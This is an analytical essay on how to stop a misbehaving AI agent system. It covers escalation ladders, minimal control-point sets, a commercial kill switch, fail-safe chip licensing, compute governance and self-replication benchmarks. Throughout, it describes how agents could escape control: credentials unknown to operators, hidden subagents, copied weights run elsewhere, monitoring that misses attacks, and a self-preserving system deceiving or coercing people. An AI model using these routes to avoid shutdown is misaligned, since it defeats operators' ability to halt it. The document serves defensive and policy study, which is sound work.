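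Colgan and colleagues instead arrange their responses as a ladder, in order of escalation:

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection or revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
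| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on infrastructure the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the host of the shared data centre | Many private parties have to act, and one missed path is enough |
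| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

The ladder puts power last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. That order is right when a utility disconnects a building, but a control point's position in the hardware or software doesn't determine how much it disrupts. Disconnecting one of the firm's accelerators may stop only a few instances, while revoking a credential shared by all 200 affects every customer. The Center's scheme is therefore more helpful for choosing an action. It also separates incidents that need different responses. An operator can stop a malicious customer of a commercial model by blocking an address, an account or the surrounding program. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require different owners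 to take several broader actions.

The ladder covers failure better. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the upper rungs may all fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system is using the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures aren't independent, because a capable system acting to keep itself running could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people involved.

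Suppose the firm has three off-switches and each fails in one incident in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one incident in 1,000. But if the engineer operates all three through the same administrator account, and an intruder or agent controls that account in one incident in 20, all three fail in at least 5 per cent of incidents, which is at least 50 times as often. A fourth switch on the same account would barely help, because it would fail in those incidents too.

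The ladder also has no rung for the job scheduler, so the firm could work through all six rungs at both its sites without stopping the script on the customer's server.

### What one commercial off-switch covers

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product named Agent Kill Switch. It works at a model proxy, a program that passes an agent's requests to a model. When an operator quarantines an agent, the proxy refuses its requests. MuleSoft advertises that an operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent instance or a whole customer account, and can restore the agent to its earlier state with a single command. It claims that tearing down the agents' environment instead takes several minutes and also halts the healthy agents. MuleSoft has an obvious interest in this comparison, but an operator who can undo a stop in seconds has less reason to hesitate over an ambiguous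 alarm.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a guide for administrators, describes a quarantine that blocks an agent's access only to proxies that use the Agent Kill Switch policy. MuleSoft's announcement makes the broader claim that a quarantine blocks the agent at every model proxy at once, so that other routes and automatic retries no longer work. An administrator has to apply the policy to each proxy, register each agent to be monitored and set up its identity. The product works only on gateways that the customer manages itself. A companion policy flags suspicious behaviour, but a person has to review the flag before anything goes into quarantine. If the administrator adds no detection rules, the companion policy forwards every request and detects nothing.

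Axios quotes the company's claim that the kill order works even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for an agent that can reach a model only through a protected proxy, because the agent's output can't change what the proxy does. It is less so for an unregistered subagent, or for one that reaches a model through a proxy the administrator forgot. If the firm bought the product and set it up correctly, it could cut off all 200 instances from the model within seconds. The quarantine wouldn't affect the scheduled script, which makes no requests to a model.

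### The smallest set that stops the firm's agents

To find a sufficient set of control points, the engineer can list every route by which the system can act and make sure that each passes through at least one point in the set. Suppose the firm has a single management program that starts, restarts and ends the instances at both sites, and that the instances have left jobs on 30 customers' servers. There are then three kinds of route:

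- A running instance sends commands through its surrounding program to a customer's server.
- The management program restarts a halted instance, which does the same.
- The scheduler on a customer's server runs a script, with no further help from the model or the firm's credentials.

Setting the number of instances to zero in the management program ends all 200 and prevents restarts, which closes the first two kinds of route. The third kind exists entirely on the customers' servers, so the set must also include all 30 schedulers. The smallest set therefore has 31 points, none of which is a chip, network link or power switch. Even if all of those at both sites were added, the set would still need all 30 schedulers.

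The firm could have made the set much smaller by requiring instances to put timed work in a queue on the firm's own server. One command would then empty the queue, and two points would be enough. This would make the system somewhat less reliable, since a customer's overnight job would fail whenever the connection to the firm was down.

The engineer should bring the instances to a safe state and end them before she clears the jobs, because running instances may schedule new jobs on servers she has already checked. She should revoke their credentials last if she needs the same credentials to enter the 30 servers. A separate cleanup credential that no instance holds would be better, because she could then revoke the others immediately. At five minutes a server, one person needs two and a half hours to clear the jobs, so she would finish in time if she started at eight but not if she started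 at midnight.

### When one credential is missing from the inventory

Suppose that an instance created an extra login key for a customer's servers and gave it to a subagent on a machine that the firm doesn't know about. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. An unused key would do no harm during the stop, but the subagent could keep using this one, because the management program doesn't control the subagent and the engineer can't revoke a key she doesn't know about.

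She needs a point that the subagent's route must pass through even if she doesn't know about the key. If the subagent gets its output from the firm's own model service, she can shut that service down, which brings the set to 32 points and cuts off everyone else who uses it. If it uses another company's model, she has to ask the customer to reject all keys except the cleanup one on every server that the missing key might open. This also locks out the customer's own staff and programs and, with eight such servers, brings the set to 39 points. It protects those servers but only contains the subagent, which is still running somewhere.

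One gap in the inventory has turned a narrow stop into a broad one. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, therefore favours knowing which credentials, tokens and network paths an agent can reach over having a single switch. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends making an inventory of all agents and giving each workload its own identity, so that an administrator can revoke one without affecting the rest. The firm should also deny its instances permission to create credentials, because new credentials could make the inventory out of date within a day.

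### When a copy of the weights is elsewhere

An unused copy of the model on a former employee's drive doesn't change which control points are needed to stop the system now, but the firm can no longer decide alone whether the model is restarted.

If someone is running the copy on rented accelerators elsewhere, the firm can't stop it through its management program, model service or two sites. Revoking credentials still keeps the copy out of customers' systems if it relies on credentials the firm knows about. The set needs at least one more point, held by whoever operates those machines. To halt the copy, the firm has to find that operator and persuade it to act. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that getting another company to shut a system down could take hours, days or longer. That range is a guess, but a firm with no emergency contact at the other company is unlikely to manage it in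 minutes.

Finding the machines may be the harder part. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues explain, it can run at many sites that are smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. If the firm can't find the copy, the points it can use won't stop the whole system. Colgan and colleagues also limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can move to new hardware before people detect it and issue an order, each stop may reach a machine the agent has already left.

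### A test for a control point

According to TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, there is no overarching design standard for AI kill switches. Anyone judging a firm's list therefore needs a way to exclude switches that exist only on paper. An entry should count as a control point only if it meets four conditions.

The list should name the person or company that can operate the control and say how to reach them at any hour. Giving everyone access is not enough. Perez describes how an escalator near Boston trapped a man in February 2026, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign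 worked, but the first shows that a stop button does little good if nobody present thinks to press it.

The entry for each stopping point should state what halts, what keeps running, how long the stop takes and who else loses service. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which Perez examines, contains a useful model for part of this. It asks developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long each change takes to reach every place where the system runs.

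**The control must not depend on the system's cooperation.** It must work whatever the model outputs, and nothing the agent can run or persuade someone to run should be able to disable it. A standing instruction to obey stop messages is worth having, but it fails this condition however well the model does in tests. Separate hardware may fail it too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. To meet this condition, the firm cannot keep the cleanup credential anywhere an instance can read it.

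MuleSoft advises its customers to try stopping and restoring an agent outside live service before they have to do it for real. That is a sensible start, but a test agent may not have the same permissions or scheduled jobs as a live one. The firm's daily stops can serve as drills if an instance has first scheduled a harmless script for two in the morning. If the engineer orders the stop at eight, she must wait until after two and check that the script didn't run before she can record a pass.

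## Whether a reliable stop needs indestructible hardware

Arguments about AI off-switches often rest on one of two claims about indestructibility, both of which misrepresent how hard it is to stop an AI system. The claim that a system is unstoppable only if nobody can destroy its hardware makes stopping it look easier than it is. It implies that ordinary computers can always be stopped, since they break easily and need electricity. Stopping a system looks harder than it is if an off-switch is assumed to be reliable only when nobody can destroy the switch.

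### Why breakable machines can be hard to stop

In a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He assumed only for the sake of argument that turning off the power would work. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time, he expected machines to take control at some stage. Axios quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them", but points out that the most capable systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

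The claim is reasonable for one machine in a known room, but it fails as a general rule. Indestructible hardware doesn't make a system unstoppable, because someone could still end a process running on a computer in an unbreakable case. Destroying hardware can also fail to stop a system. The firm's 200 instances run on fragile machines, but if someone smashed every accelerator at both sites, the script on a customer's server would still run at two in the morning.

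The trouble is that "can be stopped" has several senses:

1. It is physically possible to stop the system, because some event would halt it.
2. Some person or group knows what to do and has the access to do it.
3. They can do it before the harm occurs.
4. They can do it at a cost they would accept.

Because hardware can be destroyed, each machine may have somebody who could unplug it, but it doesn't follow that a single person could unplug them all.

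Copies make the gap wider. Suppose copies of the firm's model are running in ten places, and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. Any copy they find is easy to destroy, but if the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The investigators may also not know there is anything to look for, in which case they would have no reason to stop the model. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten runs, and it missed half of them every time. Anthropic designed these attacks specially for the test, so the figures don't show how often monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

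Dependence on a system can also make it hard to stop. In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked where the off-switch to the internet is. Plenty of people could disconnect parts of it, but hardly anyone would accept the consequences of disconnecting all of it. People also depend on AI chips. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that contains the company's processors. An official with a button that halted all of them would almost never press it. Bostrom also asked why chimpanzees had not switched off humanity, and answered that humans are intelligent adversaries who anticipate threats and plan around them.

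The mathematician Norbert Wiener was more concerned with speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he considered machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He concluded that we had better be quite sure such a machine has the purpose we really want. A working power cable doesn't help in this case, because the operator learns too late that she should have pulled it.

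A definition should therefore specify who can stop the system, how quickly, and what harm stopping it would do to others, rather than say only that it "can be stopped".

### What the undecidability result rules out

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from a mathematical result, and believe that nobody could ever stop a sufficiently capable AI. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people. The proof builds on Turing's result of 1936 that no program can decide, in every case, whether another program will eventually finish. It goes roughly as follows:

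1. Suppose there were a program, Harm, that always correctly predicted whether a program would do harm.
2. Take any harmless program T with input I. Write a new program, B, that runs T on I and does something harmful if T finishes.
3. B does harm exactly when T finishes, so Harm's verdict on B would reveal whether T finishes.
4. By Turing's result, no program can reveal that in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

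This result concerns prediction. If an engineer cuts the power to the computer running B, B stops, even if no one could have predicted what it would do next. The proof also allows for a checker that answers correctly for many programs and gives no verdict on the rest, as long as people are willing to keep those switched off.

The result does matter for a controller that lets a system run freely and halts it just before it does harm, because such a controller has to predict the harm. A system that halts at eight every evening, or whenever nobody has renewed its permission to run, doesn't need that prediction.

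### Making the stop the default

People who claim that an off-switch must be indestructible are right to worry about attacks on it. Anyone who wants a system to keep running has a reason to attack its off-switch, and other software can attack a software switch, including through commands that the system itself outputs. Some engineers would therefore build into the chip a safeguard that nobody can reprogram. One such safeguard would cut the chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, because AI programs depend on it more than most other work on the same chips. This idea assumes that the manufacturer is trustworthy and that attackers can hardly ever alter a finished chip.

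The argument for indestructibility assumes that adversaries will destroy the switch if they can, and that the system will keep running once they have. Whether it keeps running depends on how engineers built the switch. In a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the carriages holds the brakes off. If a hose tears, the pressure drops and the brakes go on, so a saboteur can't keep the train moving by cutting the pipe. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, meaning that a loss of power, signal or permission stops the system.

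| Event | If stopping needs a signal | If running needs a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody destroys the switch | The system runs and nobody can use the switch | The system stops |
| The link fails by accident | The system runs, perhaps without anyone noticing the fault | The system stops needlessly |
| Somebody forges the signal | The system stops needlessly | The system runs without permission |

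A fail-safe switch may be fragile, but its designers must make sure nobody can forge the signal to continue or bypass the part that checks it.

The Triton malware of 2017 shows why forgery matters. The attackers could have tried to disable the safety controllers at a Saudi plant, but a disabled controller may itself trigger a shutdown. They tried to reprogram the controllers instead, which could have left the plant running without working protection. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported in December 2017 that the controllers' redundant processors had failed a check on their program and that the controllers had moved to a safe state, halting the plant. The fail-safe design worked even though the attackers had already reached the controllers.

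The plant had also shut down two months earlier, and its staff had blamed a mechanical glitch, according to Martin Giles in *MIT Technology Review* in 2019. Even when a fail-safe switch stops a machine for a good reason, someone may restart it because the stop looked like a fault.

### How an embedded off-switch works

A detailed fail-safe design for AI chips comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would put thousands of small "security blocks" in each accelerator, each of which allows part of the chip to work only while it has permission. He chose this default because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each block works as follows:

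1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number for a single use, known as a nonce. The chip sends the nonces from all its blocks to whoever authorises its use, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
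5. The block does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and each operation uses up one unit of the allowance.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that job until it receives a new licence.

The nonce keeps the owner from using a licence twice. With a million chips, 10,000 blocks on each and two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matches one of the old ones is about 1 in 10²⁵. (Petrie gets the same total from 1,000 blocks per chip, a slip by a factor of ten that makes no practical difference.)

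Petrie's estimate of the space required is sound. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates. At roughly four transistors per gate, each block needs about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

An attacker has to get past every block without damaging the essential circuits next to it, whereas attackers normally need to find only one weak point. Suppose an attempt on one block succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance of succeeding on all 10,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent. A flaw in the shared design or a forged signature could defeat all the blocks on every chip at once. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block, including some that don't use random numbers and some that don't use cryptography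 at all.

Withholding licences would be a poor way to carry out an emergency stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt legitimate work, but a chip with a fresh licence could then keep running for days after the authoriser refused to renew it. The licence also limits the number of operations instead of the time, so an idle chip keeps its unused operations while its power is on. The authoriser can therefore limit how much more work the chip does, but not exactly when.

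If the blocks run out of permission at slightly different moments, the chip could produce wrong results before it stops. The stop would also cut off any instance in the middle of a database migration. The surrounding program should therefore track the allowance and bring the instances to a safe state before permission runs out.

### Firmware licences and the CNAS operating licence

Chipmakers could introduce a simpler licence sooner by using firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such schemes into three parts: a licence for a set amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. It describes an earlier firmware design by Petrie that counts clock cycles, the steady ticks that pace a processor.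 Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. Intel already uses the basic idea commercially, selling licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

Petrie himself warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat the firmware version at a single point. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a sturdier design in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip would check for approved, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either was missing, the module would block the chip.

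| Design | What checks for permission | What happens without it | Use on existing chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Firmware, with the chip's existing security hardware | The chip stops or slows down | Possible on some, through an update | A single point of failure |
| CNAS operating licence | A dedicated security module | The module blocks the chip | No, for the hardened version | One module guards the whole chip |
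| Embedded off-switch | Thousands of separate blocks | Each block stops its essential job | No | Needs a new chip design, and similar blocks may share a flaw |

Slowing a chip down doesn't stop the system running on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would ruin most attempts to train a large model. But an agent needs to output only a few words to delete a customer's directory, and it could still do that at 1 per cent of its usual speed. To count as an off-switch, a firmware licence would need to specify a full halt.

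CNAS would introduce its scheme in stages, starting with firmware updates for exported chips. It would then make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent trace for an inspector to find, and finally make them fully tamper-proof. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years for the technical work, and Ansari expects another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. CNAS published its proposal in January 2024, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

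### How much resistance to tampering is enough

No one can make a chip that withstands every attack, and Ansari argues that nobody needs to. He sorts adversaries into three tiers by what they can realistically do:

- **Commercial actors**, who want to avoid fees or reporting rules, mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware. Existing protections, if manufacturers enforce them properly, can in principle deal with this.
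- **Well-resourced groups outside government** can also attack the hardware physically, but only selectively.
- **Nation states** can examine and alter individual chips in specialist laboratories. Doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much, so the greater danger is that a state corrupts the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

Ansari's standard is that tampering should cost the first two kinds of adversary more than compliance would, and should leave evidence when a state does it. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors detect violations but can't physically prevent them. The comparison suits a treaty better than an off-switch. If a state unlocks its chips in March and inspectors discover this in June, the treaty has partly worked, but whatever was running on the chips has already run for three months.

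Petrie's design is meant mainly to resist a secret project with a billion dollars and no state backing, which falls in Ansari's second tier. Ansari doubts the design most against this tier. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such small circuits against physical attack takes extra area, power and design effort, and Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget. The extra area alone is unlikely to make the design impractical. Even if protection tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would need only 1.5 per cent as many transistors as an H100. The extra power and design work are harder to estimate without a prototype.

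Past failures of secure hardware give reason for caution. Ansari recounts that researchers repeatedly found serious vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs from the computer's owner, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. They also found flaws in comparable systems for smaller devices, he adds. RAND reported that the security features on Nvidia's H100 do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack, because Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share machines and never touch them.

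Some of this evidence is less damaging to Petrie's design than it looks. Several of the attacks on SGX extracted secrets, but his main type of block holds only a public key, which is useless to an attacker. Other attacks disrupted the protected computation itself. His design relies on having many separate blocks to withstand those, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

All of Ansari's adversaries are people. An AI system can't open a chip and rework its circuits without human help, so it would have to attack through software or persuade a person to act for it. For the firm's agent, a cheap relay in a locked room, which the agent's outputs can't affect, could be a safer switch than a hardened chip that accepts remote updates. Resistance to physical attack matters when whoever has the hardware wants the system to keep running, as a thief or an uncooperative government would.

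### False stops and the licensing key

A fail-safe switch stops the machine whenever the switch breaks. In Petrie's design, every extra block makes the chip harder to unlock but adds another part that must work. If each block has a one in a million chance of failing in a year, a chip with 10,000 blocks has about a 1 per cent chance of losing at least one. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, nearly three would fail every day. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about enclosures that react to tampering, since even rare false alarms can interfere with training across thousands of chips. A designer could let a chip keep working with a few dead blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

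Petrie replies that chipmakers already manage such risks for the many other components they add to a chip. That is a fair answer about manufacturing defects, but it doesn't cover working chips whose licences fail to arrive. Every allowance resets to zero when the power goes off, so a data centre recovering from a blackout would need new licences before its chips could do anything.

The fail-safe design has moved much of the need for protection from the switch to the private key. Theft of the key would let the thief issue unlimited licences. Its loss would be worse in another way, because chips that accept only that key would stop permanently as their allowances ran out. Making backups reduces the risk of loss but gives thieves more places to look. Petrie therefore suggests dividing control among several parties, so that nobody can sign a licence alone. To see how much this helps, suppose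 that in a given period each storage site has a 5 per cent chance of a theft and a 5 per cent chance of destruction, and that the sites are independent:

| How the authoriser stores the key | Chance that a thief can sign licences | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Two complete copies | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Five shares, any three of which can sign | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from any one theft.

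### Abuse and Nvidia's objection

Whoever controls the licences can halt other people's computers, with or without a good reason. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, since it would give the few states that produce chips great leverage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That safeguard works if enforcement means sending a stop command, but in a fail-safe scheme a party can enforce by withholding a licence, which it can do without anyone's approval.

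Who can abuse the scheme then depends on how many signatures are required. With five holders and a threshold of three, at least three have to refuse before the chips stop. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. Ansari mentions a proposal that all or a majority of a group of governments should have to approve certain operations, and thinks this could reduce any single party's control over the off-switch. That is right for a majority rule, but a unanimity rule would let each government stop the chips on its own.

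PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* recounts that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia said they did not, and in August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. He called kill switches a gift to hackers and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that gave officials a way to read users' messages but turned out to have serious flaws, which researchers discovered.

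Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in keeping restrictions off them, but part of its objection is sound. It applies best to secret controls with a single point of failure. CNAS argues for openly declared licences that require no secret monitoring, and Petrie's blocks are designed not to be a single point of failure. The licensing authority may well be such a point, however. An attacker who could block the authority's messages or destroy its keys could halt every chip that depends on it, and Nvidia is right to raise this new danger.

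The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker. Stealing the Clipper keys would have let someone read other people's private messages, while stealing Petrie's licensing key would let them run chips without permission, as any chip owner can today. CNAS would also apply licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which would exclude most hospital scanners.

Nvidia has since accepted some remote oversight. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the US to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a US bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require chipmakers to track advanced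 processors and report suspected diversion. Both measures would help locate chips but would not provide a way to shut them down.

### Chips already sold

An embedded switch cannot protect chips that have already been made. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such mechanisms will keep growing while the mechanisms are being developed, so they especially value anything that can be retrofitted. Firmware updates are the obvious candidate, but an owner who wants to avoid the licence has good reason to refuse them. Baker and colleagues add that insecure chips may need replacing, though some monitoring devices could be attached to existing ones.

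Growth in the supply of chips would help somewhat. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, the older chips would provide half the total after ten months and about 6 per cent after forty.

That would matter for training the largest models, which takes tens of thousands of chips, and Petrie's stated aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. It would matter much less for running a stolen copy of the firm's model. The weights take up 1 terabyte and an H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen old H100s could hold them.

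## How far control of compute is control of the system

Proposals for controlling AI often begin with compute, because every system needs some, and people can find chips, count them and switch them off. But a model that fits on thirteen old H100s needs very little of the world's compute. Anyone drafting a definition therefore has to decide whether controlling a system means controlling the hardware it runs on.

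### The case for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through compute. Its central claim, quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain.

Ansari explains the first three terms. Training a large model takes physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect the training. Governments can keep people from getting advanced chips through export controls and licences. Counting the operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the model may be able to do. Weights, data and algorithms are much harder to control this way, because anyone who has them can copy them.

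The supply chain is concentrated at several stages. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading accelerators, and Nvidia designs most of them. Design has become somewhat less concentrated. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, and Huawei sells its own in China, although HotHardware named only Nvidia, AMD and Intel as makers of the hardware. Google and Amazon still depend on TSMC, so manufacturing remains more concentrated than design. Ansari argued in April 2026 that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls feasible is shrinking, and may last only about as long as it would take to develop and deploy them.

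Cutting off compute also doesn't require anyone to understand why a model behaves as it does.

The case for controlling AI through compute is strongest when the aim is to prevent someone from building a new system. Export controls determine who can buy chips, but they don't stop people from running chips they already own. Counting operations may show how capable a model is, but not whether an instance of it has left a script on a customer's server.

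### How many accelerators an agent needs

The firm's model is about the same size as Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025. K2 has roughly a trillion weights, which take up about 1 terabyte at one byte each.

Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights at a time, and Moonshot trained it on about 15.5 trillion tokens, so training took roughly

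6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 2 million accelerator-hours, or 2,000 accelerators working for six weeks.

Running the model takes far less hardware than training it. Servers usually contain eight H100s each, so the firm would need two servers to hold the weights. Their 16 accelerators have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 280 for working memory. They could run an instance today, but would need almost 15 years to train the model.

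One loaded copy of the weights can serve many instances at once, so the firm doesn't need 200 copies for its 200 instances. If each instance needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, a pair of servers can handle 28 instances, and eight pairs, with 128 accelerators in total, can handle all 200. If every instance had its own copy, the firm would need 3,200 accelerators.

For comparison, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites the research firm Cleanview's count of 59 data centres that plan to generate their own power. Their combined capacity is about 90 gigawatts, an average of roughly 1.5 gigawatts each. The table allows 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling.

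| What is running | H100s | Power | Share of a 1.5-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance, with weights compressed to half a byte | 8 | 12 kW | 0.0008% |
| One instance | 16 | 24 kW | 0.0016% |
| 200 instances sharing copies | 128 | 192 kW | 0.013% |
| 200 instances, each with its own copy | 3,200 | 4.8 MW | 0.32% |
| The whole site | 1,000,000 | 1.5 GW | 100% |

These are rough figures. Compressing the weights may make the model less accurate, and newer accelerators have more memory, so the firm would need fewer of them. Even if 200 instances needed ten times the estimate, they would still use little more than a thousandth of the site.

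Monitoring designed to catch training would probably miss an agent of this size. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's accelerator-hours and set warnings at certain levels. With a warning at a million hours, the provider would notice the training run about halfway through, the 128 accelerators after 11 months, and the 16 after seven years. Baker and colleagues limit their plan for verifying international agreements to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so that inspectors don't intrude on smaller activities. All 200 instances could run below that limit.

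Electricity meters have a similar weakness. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an early open model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The firm's 200 instances would draw slightly more than that, but a meter can't distinguish them from a climate simulation using the same power. Software that monitors how the chips behave can do better, and in one set of tests it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested it on people trying to disguise their work, and recognising training is a different task from recognising one agent among thousands of ordinary customers.

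### Where copies can run

The small number of accelerators matters most when other people have the weights. A stop at the firm's two sites will halt every instance if the firm has the only copy, but if it has published the weights, anyone with two suitable servers can run the model, and neither the firm nor a court can recall the copies. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that open models make incidents harder to detect because people can run and modify them without being monitored.

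Governments could control nearly all the world's compute and still leave many places for a copy to run. Suppose the world had 10 million accelerators like the H100 and a group of governments could halt 99 per cent of them. The remaining 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 copies, at 16 chips each. Some of those chips would probably be in countries that had refused to join, and someone determined to keep the system running would take it there. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can also divide the work among several others.

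An agent can sometimes move without its model. Colgan and colleagues remark that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. That is plausible for the program around the model, which may take up only a few megabytes, but very few devices can run a terabyte of weights. If an instance copies its program to a customer's laptop but still gets its output from the firm's model service, shutting down that service leaves the program unable to get new output. Compute is therefore a much better control point for a model that only a few sites can run than for the lighter software around it.

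### Whether a system can copy itself

A person can copy weights to another site, but a system that could do this itself would be harder to contain. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and compute, getting the weights out, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The team built 20 families of tasks covering these parts and tested five models.

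Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when given the hardest versions. The models could rent machines from cloud providers and extract weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that they were improving rapidly.

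The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. That caveat matters because completing the whole process is harder than passing its parts separately. A system with an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four in only 13 per cent of attempts. But if it could try 20 times without anyone noticing, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

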